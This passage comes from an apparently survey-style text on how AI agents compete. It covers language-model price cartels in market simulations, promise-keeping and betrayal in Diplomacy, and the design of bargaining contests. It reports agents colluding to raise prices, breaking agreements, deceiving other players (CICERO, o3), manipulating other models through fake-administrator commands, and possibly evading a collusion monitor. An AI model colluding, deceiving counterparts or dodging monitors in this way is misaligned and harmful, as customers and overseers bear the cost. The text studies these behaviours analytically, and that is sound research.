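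The storage charge made early orders more expensive, but agents still had a reason to place them because parts were still cheapest on the first day. The 2005 rule directly targeted the false requests that made blocking possible. A designer who finds an exploit should therefore look for the step that makes it profitable before adding a general charge. FreeAgent's success is also a reason to invite entrants to attack the repaired rules, because a simulation that varies one quantity will miss a new exploit.

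### Price agreements among language models

Manufacturers in the supply chain game hurt one another by competing too hard. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing on prices, at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported a test of whether language models would do this. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers name prices and customers prefer the cheapest. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

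In runs where the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In its first message, one agent warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents copied one another's prices to the penny from a public list. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete hard, but under collusion the shared price stays well above cost.

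The theory of repeated games explains why sellers do not need to talk. Suppose *n* sellers together earn *M* in each round at a high price and share it equally, and let *p* again be the probability of another round. If all keep to the price, each expects *M*/(*n*(1 − *p*)) in total. A seller that goes slightly lower takes nearly all of *M* once. If the others then cut their prices to cost forever, it earns nothing more. The high price is therefore an equilibrium when

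*p* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers can sustain collusion only if the probability of another round is at least two thirds, and eight sellers only if it is at least seven eighths. Sellers need to see each other's prices so that they can punish a cut, but they do not need to exchange messages.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has studied a more complex market in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent has to manage stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and deal with disruptions. The Arena version places several agents' machines at the same location and lets the agents email one another. Futurism described an early contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and congratulated itself when the plan worked.

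Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make a deal. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was more than twice Opus 4.8's.

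Agreements did not always last. In a summer 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and each paid $1.50 per drink. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each seller earns $19.50 a day. If Sol charged a cent less, it would sell all 90 drinks and earn $57.60. Its partners would lose all their sales, while customers would save one cent and still pay 64 cents above cost. A betrayal inside a cartel helps customers much only if it starts a price war. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, not Sol, had the highest average balance,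 at $11,182, although many decisions other than drink prices affected the final balances.

Some agents have proposed ways to share the gains from a cartel. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* studied sellers who could chat while they traded. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes such messages, including one in which a seller suggested a minimum price of $25 and insisted on a strict rotation to keep prices high. A rotation relies on messages more than simple price matching does, because each seller has to know when its turn comes.

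### A market divided without messages

Two firms can also avoid competition by selling different products. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two firms that could each make two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. The firms' agents saw past prices, outputs and profits and kept notes between rounds, but could not send messages.

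The setup followed an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. The table shows what a firm can earn per round.

| What the firms do | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its output independently | 63.3 for both products | 1,444 |
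| Each sells only its cheaper product | 70 for both products | 1,800 |
| One keeps to the division, the other enters both markets | 60 and 70 | 1,200 and 2,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by a quarter and reduces customers' gains from trade by a third. The division is an equilibrium if the firms punish entry by competing forever afterwards and the probability of another round is at least 0.36.

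Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned it. In the third, a monitoring program checked public data for signs of collusion and could warn, fine or suspend firms from the market. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent for repeated violations. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

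| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini's collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Penalties reduced the score in all six groups of runs, including the three that paired different models. A penalty deters a selfish firm from colluding if the chance of receiving it, multiplied by its cost, is at least as large as the extra profit. In the example above, dividing the market brings an extra 356 a round and a 35 percent fine costs 630, so the fine would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 57 percent of the time.

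The threat of penalties alone did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. Agents in this condition also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the reminders.

The study's measure of collusion is a bigger problem. It depends on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's output is. The monitoring program looked for the same two signs, so a firm that learned to avoid them would seem to have stopped colluding even if prices stayed high. Total profits did fall by 16 percent compared with the condition without a rule, but the fines account for part of that fall.

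Specialisation can also benefit customers, since each product then comes from the firm that makes it more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled at about 80 and 5. If these are units of output, the price would have been 57.5, lower than the 63.3 that independent firms would charge, so customers would not have been overcharged even though the market looked divided. A regulator applying the test of harm to outsiders would need to measure prices and customers' gains as well as market shares.

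### Whether removing communication is enough

The experiments show fairly clearly that blocking communication is not enough to prevent collusion. Anthropic's sellers matched prices without a communication channel, and the Cournot firms never had one. Agents can also signal through their moves, as Southampton's programs did when they could not send messages and used their first few moves as a code.

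The same team wrote those programs, so they had an agreement in advance. Copies of a language model may coordinate without one. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Agents this similar might also settle on the same price without discussing it. But similarity does not always favour cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. In the Cournot study, pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so similarity is not necessary for dividing a market either.

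Closing a channel could still make collusion slower or less precise, especially for schemes such as rotation. Researchers could measure this by comparing how far prices stay above cost with and without the channel. But closing it also removes evidence of collusion, because a message proposing a minimum price is easier to recognise as collusion than matching prices, which may simply result from competition.

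A designer could instead make price cuts harder for rivals to see. If sellers notice a cut only after *k* rounds, the seller that made it takes nearly all of *M* for those rounds, and the high price is an equilibrium only if *p*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers and a delay of five rounds, the probability of another round must be at least 0.92, compared with 0.67 when sellers notice after one round. But customers need to see prices to find the cheapest seller, and a seller's agent can usually look wherever a customer can.

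The chance of another round needed to sustain a high price also rises with the number of sellers, reaching 98 percent with 50 sellers. Results from two or three agents may therefore overstate the risk in a large market. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a few agents negotiating prices are too small a group to show how a society of agents behaves. But software agents that update prices every minute could easily meet the 98 percent threshold, because another round almost always follows.

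## Keeping promises in Diplomacy without a court

When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had just proposed, the other sellers had nobody to complain to and could respond only by setting their own prices. Players of the board game Diplomacy are in the same position every turn, so contests between Diplomacy programs are a good test of whether selfish agents can make one another keep promises.

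### Why players need one another

Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect at the same time.

Each unit in Diplomacy has a strength of 1, so a unit attacking alone cannot dislodge another. A second unit, even one belonging to a different player, can support the attack and raise its strength to 2, which is enough to dislodge an unsupported defender. Players therefore trade promises of support and promises to stay out of each other's territory, but the rules don't require anyone to keep them.

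Suppose France and Germany agree to stay out of Burgundy, a province next to Paris. If France trusts the agreement, it can send the army guarding that border elsewhere. But Germany gains most by moving in when the border is unguarded, and France sees the German order only after its own army has left.

Two features of Diplomacy make promises harder to sustain than in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Only one player can reach 18 centres, so allies who both want to win must eventually turn on each other. The balance of power also changes during the game, and a betrayed player may be too weak to retaliate.

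Talking seems to help players even though nothing enforces their promises. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, tracked eight negotiating tactics in games between people. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centres in that game year, and the correlation was strongest, at 0.24, for messages about specific moves. However, players who are doing well may simply have more allies to write to.

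### Two ways to make an agreement

The clearest study of promise-keeping in the game is DeepMind's *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with agents that played without talking. These agents had first learned to imitate human players and then improved through trial and error. One neural network suggested moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers then tested two protocols that let pairs of players negotiate agreements about the next turn.

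Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible agreement was peace. Each agent chose which others to offer it to, and peace took effect between two agents if both had offered it. Neither could then attack the other's units, enter the other's supply centres or help anyone else do so.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, an agent could offer each of the others a deal that fixed all of both agents' orders. Each agent then chose one deal from those it had made or received, and a deal took effect only if both sides chose it. An agent that offered one-sided deals was therefore likely to lose its partners to better offers.

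An agent decided whether to offer peace by simulating the next turn many times, both with and without the agreement. It offered peace if its estimated chance of winning was higher with the agreement.

For the more detailed deals, the program used the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method in game theory, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose two agents have a 10 and a 14 percent chance of winning without a deal. One deal would raise these chances to 16 and 15 percent, and another to 13 and 17 percent. The gains multiply to 6 × 1 = 6 for the first deal and 3 × 3 = 9 for the second, so the agents prefer the second, although its total gain is smaller. Either agent could also make a deal with another player, so the program simulated the other players' bargaining and adjusted the no-deal figures accordingly.

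At first, the software forced agents to keep their agreements. Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones and played 10,000 games for each mixture. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents under the Mutual Proposal protocol and up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

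### What breaking an agreement earned

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their agreements, as the real game does. They wrote two kinds of deviator, both of which negotiated exactly like the honest agents. The Simple Deviator ignored its agreements when choosing moves. The Conditional Deviator assumed its partner would keep the agreement, and broke it whenever its best move overall looked even slightly better than its best move within the agreement.

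Both deviators did better than agents that always kept their word. Even the Simple Deviator had a clear advantage, because its partners still restricted their own moves. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

The researchers tested two kinds of defender. Both kept their own agreements and behaved like ordinary negotiators until another player broke an agreement with them. The Binary Negotiator then refused all deals with that player for the rest of the game. The Sanctioning Agent attacked that player, choosing moves to maximise its own chance of winning minus that player's chance.

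Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, but they could still have one when there were few Binary Negotiators. Attacking them worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

The difference makes sense in a game about territory. A deviator that loses one trading partner can still deal with others and keep what it took, but it can lose those gains if it is attacked.

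### A deviator that learned when to betray

The Conditional Deviator was an easy opponent for the sanctioners because it provoked them early in the game for small gains. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a betrayal was large enough and its partners' ability to make things worse by retaliating was low enough. The second condition could hold if the partners were weak, or if one was so dominant that it would probably attack anyway.

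The researchers searched for the most profitable thresholds in games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each setting.

| Result with the best settings | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the deviator won than a sanctioner | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
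| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games it won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The remaining advantage of 1.7 percent was tiny. If every game had one winner, it would mean winning about 14.5 percent of games, compared with 14.3 percent for each sanctioner. The threat of retaliation had made honesty the best choice in almost every turn.

The share of agreements kept can overstate a player's reliability, though, because a player that keeps hundreds of minor agreements and breaks the one that decides the game would also score close to 100 percent. The Learned Deviator betrayed its partners late, when they had little time or strength left to respond, much as a selfish player defects in the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Its 53 percent success rate after a betrayal doesn't show how much the betrayal helped, because the agent waited for favourable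 positions and might have won many of those games anyway.

### Who pays for punishment

A Sanctioning Agent will accept a worse position for itself if the deviator loses more. Suppose one move would leave the sanctioner with a 15 percent chance of winning and the deviator with 20 percent, while another would leave them with 13 and 12 percent. The sanctioner subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, so it scores the first move at 15 − 20 = −5 and the second at 13 − 12 = 1. It chooses the second, which lowers its own chance of winning by 2 percentage points and the deviator's by 8.

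The deviator loses 8 points. If all seven players' chances add up to 100 percent, the other five together gain 10 points without doing anything. Punishing a deviator therefore mainly benefits the bystanders, and each player would rather leave it to someone else.

Whether punishers lose by punishing depends on whom they play. If nobody breaks an agreement, they never have to punish, and they do as well as ordinary negotiators. If deviators are in the minority, punishers still win more often than deviators do. But an agent that kept its word and never punished could do better than the punishers, as long as enough others were still willing to punish. As more agents break their word, punishers lose more by punishing and are more tempted to stop.

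Kramár and colleagues concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves, and cooperation could slowly decline. The researchers suggested that playing several games against the same opponents, or tracking players' reputations, might prevent this.

### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

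In the same year, Meta introduced CICERO, which negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

CICERO used a planning program to choose moves and a language model to write messages that fit the plan. Its designers described it as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

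*AI Deception* (2023) uses game transcripts to dispute both claims. It argues that CICERO planned deceptions in advance, broke deals and betrayed allies once they were no longer useful. When CICERO returned after an absence in one game, a human player asked where it had been, and its reply mentioned a girlfriend.

The dispute is partly about what honesty requires. CICERO can send a message that matches its plan and later change the plan. Under a narrow definition, the message was not a lie, but an ally who moved its armies in reliance on it is harmed as much as if it had been. The charge of premeditated deception is more serious because a later change of plan cannot explain such deception.

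CICERO's success is also weak evidence about whether honesty helps an agent win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that it relied more on strong strategy than on the alliance-building typical of top human players, and that its messages were mostly transactional. It might have won as often if it had kept its promises more or less often. To find out, researchers would need to change how it keeps promises without changing its tactical skill, as Kramár and colleagues did with their agents.

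### Language models at the board

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game without special training. That June, the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a contest in which 18 models played in games of seven. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, privately or to everyone.

Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* reports that OpenAI's o3 was the main winner across 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won once, and that o3 misled Claude with a false offer of a four-way draw. The organisers' launch note on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, describes o3 as "lying and backstabbing its way to victory" and reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing.

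These accounts suggest that betrayal was an advantage, but o3 may simply have been better at the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. o3 averaged 41.2 points, Kimi K2 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. These differences are too small to show which model was best.

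When o3 and Kimi K2 played the same opponents with no talking allowed, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations had held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, promises had some influence even on the model with a reputation for betrayal. But they did not test whether the lead was reliably larger without talking, so the explanation remains a guess.

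To measure betrayal, one copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and another checked them against France's next orders. Four models were tested this way, in eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent. The table shows the rates for different kinds of promise.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
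|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Kimi made more promises to join attacks, a kind of promise that all four models often broke, but this explains little of the gap. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them.

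Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic, with models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom. But incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order that fits an ally's move. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders, and the researchers found that support orders were often invalid. They also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The figures are therefore better evidence of how far an ally could rely on these models than of how often the models meant to deceive.

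Prompts changed the models' play considerably. Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 59 percent of the time with the original prompt, 46 percent with early instructions that mildly encouraged attacks, and 24 percent with the most aggressive prompt, which told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. Duffy and colleagues did not measure broken promises in this experiment, so it does not show whether the aggressive prompts made models less trustworthy.

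### What players need to enforce promises themselves

Kramár and colleagues' agents could always tell when another player had broken an agreement, because each agreement specified which orders it allowed. Promises in ordinary language are harder to judge. When Duffy and colleagues compared three versions of their GPT-4o judge on 50 messages, the versions agreed 84 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A player that cannot tell a lie from a mistake or a misunderstanding has less reason to accept the losses that come with retaliating.

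An agent that breaks an agreement may also persuade others not to punish it. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all the other players, run by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Commands from a fake administrator worked best, winning over their targets in 31 percent of attempts, compared with 11 percent for lies. The Sanctioning Agents could not be persuaded this way because they never forgave a breach, but that policy would work badly if breaches were often accidental.

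Researchers also have to distinguish retaliation for broken promises from ordinary rivalry. In Duffy and colleagues' games, players generally became less friendly towards a model as its army grew. Others may therefore attack a strong player even if it has kept every promise. To test whether players punish broken promises, researchers could compare how others treat two equally strong players, only one of which has broken an agreement.

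The DeepMind experiment shows that players can deter most betrayals without a court, provided that breaches are obvious, most players punish them and enough of the game remains for punishment to hurt. The researchers programmed the agents to punish, so the experiment does not show whether selfish agents would choose to do so. Researchers could use language models to help answer this question by telling them only to win, recording their agreements in a form that everyone can check, and counting how often a betrayed player gives up some chance of winning to attack its betrayer.

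## Bargaining contests and what their protocols reward

In Diplomacy, a deal is useful only if the other player chooses to keep it. Most bargaining contests remove this problem by making accepted offers binding. The agents compete over the terms and can fail to reach a deal.

### Making and answering offers

Many of these contests use the alternating-offers protocol, in which two agents take turns making offers until one accepts the other's offer, one walks away or time runs out. An agent's reservation value is the value of the worst deal it would accept, usually what it would get without a deal.

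Suppose an employer and a job candidate negotiate over salary and days of working from home. Each side gives a deal a score from 0 to 1, called its utility. Days at home make up 80 percent of the candidate's score and salary 20 percent, while the employer's weights are the reverse.

| Deal | Candidate's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway on both issues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The candidate gets its way on home days, the employer on salary | 0.8 | 0.8 |

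Both prefer the second deal, but neither knows how much the other cares about each issue. The candidate also has a reason to hide its priorities, since an employer who learns that salary matters little to the candidate may offer a lower salary and give nothing in return. If the candidate has another job offer worth 0.6, that is its reservation value, and it should reject the halfway deal.

A deadline and discounting penalize agents for taking longer to find a better deal. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest in which each pair had three minutes to agree and got nothing if they failed. A deal of utility *U* at time *t* was worth *U* × *d*ᵗ, where *t* ran from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and *d* was the discount factor. With *d* at 0.5, the 0.8 deal is worth 0.57 halfway through and 0.4 at the deadline. If the employer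 and candidate need more than about 68 percent of their time to find it, they would have done better to meet halfway at the start.

### Tough agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) since 2010. Entrants write programs that must negotiate without knowing their opponents' strategies or preferences. In 2011, 18 teams entered, and the best eight reached the final. The finalists also supplied the scenarios, which ranged from one issue with three possible outcomes to eight issues with 390,625 outcomes. The organisers ranked agents by their average utility and erased their memories between negotiations, so no agent could build a reputation.

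Baarslag and colleagues tested how the finalists conceded to two simple opponents. The best agents exploited the opponent that conceded steadily. Against the opponent that never conceded, some finalists accepted a poor deal, while others held out and risked getting nothing. How much an agent conceded was less closely related to its score against this opponent than against the first.

According to *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016), researchers classed IAMcrazyHaggler as the most competitive agent of 2010, but Agent K won that year. Baarslag and colleagues found that some strategies scored well only when the field included weak opponents, and did not necessarily do well against top agents or copies of themselves.

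In a simple bargaining game, two agents divide one unit. A tough agent insists on 0.7, and a flexible one accepts 0.3 from a tough agent but splits equally with another flexible one. Two tough agents never agree and get nothing. If tough agents make up a share *x* of the field, each averages 0.7(1 − *x*), while a flexible agent averages 0.3*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*). Tough agents do better than flexible ones only while *x* is below 40 percent. In a field with few tough agents, a tough agent could win the tournament, but if the next year's entrants copied it, they would do badly.

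An agent's ranking depends on the scenarios as well as its opponents. DoNA came second in ANAC 2014, but *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that every other agent beat it in a later experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. Estimating a payoff table and looking for its equilibria, as researchers did for the supply chain game, can reduce the dependence on which agents enter. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, apply this method to language models negotiating how to divide a set of items.

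### Many negotiations in one market

An agent that negotiates with several partners cannot judge each deal separately. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes two leagues built around this problem. In the main league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, as a job hunter who kept only the best offer in one scenario and as a buyer who needed a certain total quantity in another. Planning for later deals quickly became too complicated to compute, and two of the top three agents assumed there would be no later deals.

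In the supply chain league, each agent ran a factory and negotiated with several suppliers or customers at once. The organisers fixed some contracts for raw materials and final products, and the agents had to negotiate the rest. Agents paid penalties for failing to meet their obligations, and the organisers ranked them by profit.

Suppose a factory needs 10 units and is negotiating with two suppliers. If it asks each for 10, it may end up with 20. If it asks each for 5 and one negotiation fails, it will be 5 short and may have to pay a penalty. A factory that bargains hard therefore risks losing the deal and, as a result, can also break a promise to a customer.

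The league had two tracks. In the simpler one, goods spoiled after a day. In the other, factories could store goods at a cost and negotiated delivery dates. Three new agents shared first place in the simpler track, with scores from 1.0892 to 1.0896. One concentrated on avoiding losses, another adjusted its demands to its estimate of the market, and the third aimed to share gains fairly and agree quickly. The previous year's winner scored slightly higher, at 1.0915. The results therefore don't favour any one style of bargaining. Aydoğan and colleagues note that the winners of both tracks relied more on rules of thumb suited to this market than on complex models of their opponents.

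### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

ANAC's programs mostly exchange offers, whereas language models can also try to charm or pressure each other. In early 2025, researchers at MIT invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on 180,098 negotiations between agents designed by 278 people. In the preliminary round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair, each playing both roles against every opponent.

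The organisers used four measures.

| Measure | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Value claimed | How much the price improved on the agent's alternative or, for contracts, the agent's own points |
| Value created | Both sides' points added together (contracts only) |
| Impression | The other agent's rating of the outcome, the process, fairness and the relationship |
| Efficiency | The number of messages |

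Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and self-advocacy), and an agent could score high on both. Warmer agents claimed more value, created more and left better impressions. More dominant agents also claimed more value in price negotiations, but dominance had no clear overall benefit on the other measures.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. About a third of negotiations in the final failed, so an agent could gain a lot by reaching a deal.

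How much an agent gained from warmth depended on the score the organisers set for failing to agree on a contract, which was 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 75 percent of the time and earns 2,400 points from each, while a tough one reaches a deal 60 percent of the time and earns 2,700. The warm agent averages 1,925 points and the tough one 1,820. If failure scored 1,500 points instead, the tough agent would lead by 2,220 to 2,175 with no change in either agent's behaviour. The tough agent leads whenever failure scores more than 1,200.

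Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has much more power, because a negotiator with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

The final ranking combined the value an agent claimed with the other agent's impression of it. At least one entry manipulated the opposing model through its messages and claimed a lot of value, but poor ratings from its opponents lowered its overall ranking. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), NegoMate won. It worked through its goals, priorities and walkaway point before each negotiation. An agent called The Art of the Deal, told to use "ruthless tactics", did badly because opponents often walked away. Therapist 2.0 did well by building rapport and then using what it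 learned to get as much as possible.

Entrants did not anticipate the value of warmth. The 157 people Vaccaro and colleagues followed across both rounds submitted agents that were, on average, less warm and more dominant after seeing the first results.

These effects are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. To separate the two, researchers could take one set of instructions and change only its tone. The contest also used a single model, which may respond to friendliness more than others do, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. The impressions also came from models, although in a separate check, models' ratings of negotiations correlated fairly well (0.58) with those of the people who took part.

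### Haggling among five models

The MIT contest used the same model throughout and varied the instructions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) instead compared five models from 2025 under the same instructions. The model may matter more, since Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found that it affected results more than the instructions did when agents traded real books.

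Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The buyer had a private maximum price, and the seller had a private minimum. In 400 listings, the buyer's maximum was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200, any deal would cost at least one side money. The seller named the first price, and the pair had up to ten rounds.

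The researchers measured how the two sides divided the gain. If a seller will accept as little as $60, a buyer will pay up to $100, and they agree on $90, the seller gets $30 of the $40 available, a share of 75 percent. The table covers the listings where a deal could benefit both sides. DeepSeek's deal rates are calculated from its shares and overall scores.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
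|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, which helped it close deals. As a buyer, it conceded least. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more patient than Gemini 2.5 Flash and held firmer on price as a seller, so it won a large share but closed the fewest deals. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

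Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as price discrimination, because starting high and coming down gradually lets a seller discover how much each buyer will pay. But the five models differ in many ways besides their opening prices, so comparing them can't show that high openings caused o3's success. A direct test would be to have another model open at o3's prices and check whether its results improve.

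An agent can be friendly in tone and firm on price, as Therapist 2.0 was, so this need not conflict with the MIT result. The Yale contest also gave agents no credit for the impression they made on the other side, and they negotiated only a price, so they could not create extra value by trading one issue for another.

Sellers may have benefited from naming the first price. When o3 played itself, the seller took 67.7 percent of the gain, even though both sides were equally skilled. DeepSeek's split against itself was almost even, so going first is not always such an advantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study with newer models, varied who made the first proposal. It concludes that a model's bargaining advantage depends on the opponent, calling it "relational, not intrinsic".

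### How the scoring rule selects a style

The same results can produce different winners under different scoring rules. Imagine three agents that each negotiate 100 times and get nothing when they fail to agree.

| Style | Agreements | Own utility per agreement | Joint utility per agreement | Own total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 70 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 56 | 84 |
| Looks for trades | 80 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 52 | 112 |
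| Yielding | 100 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 45 | 110 |

A tough agent earns the most points for itself, an agent that looks for trades produces the most joint value, and an agent that yields reaches the most agreements.

Real contests contain similar reversals. In an ANAC-style tournament in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), the winner averaged 0.795 in utility. An agent called RandomCounterOfferParty averaged only 0.440 and its opponents averaged 0.957, but it reached agreement every time, so no agent could have beaten it on agreement rate. In the Yale contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from second among sellers to last if the researchers counted only deals.

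Counting agreements also rewards deals that an agent should refuse. When o3 was the buyer and no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations. And the count stops distinguishing between agents once they nearly always agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, all 1,440 negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max ended in a deal.

Scoring agents on their own gains has a different weakness, because the best bargaining style then depends on how much an agent loses when an offer is rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and specially built statistical agents in bargaining games with several players. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected them. The same approach could fail in a supply chain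 where a missed deal brings a penalty. A designer choosing an agent for a real market should therefore set the contest's payoff for a failed deal close to the market's own, and check whether the ranking changes when that payoff changes.

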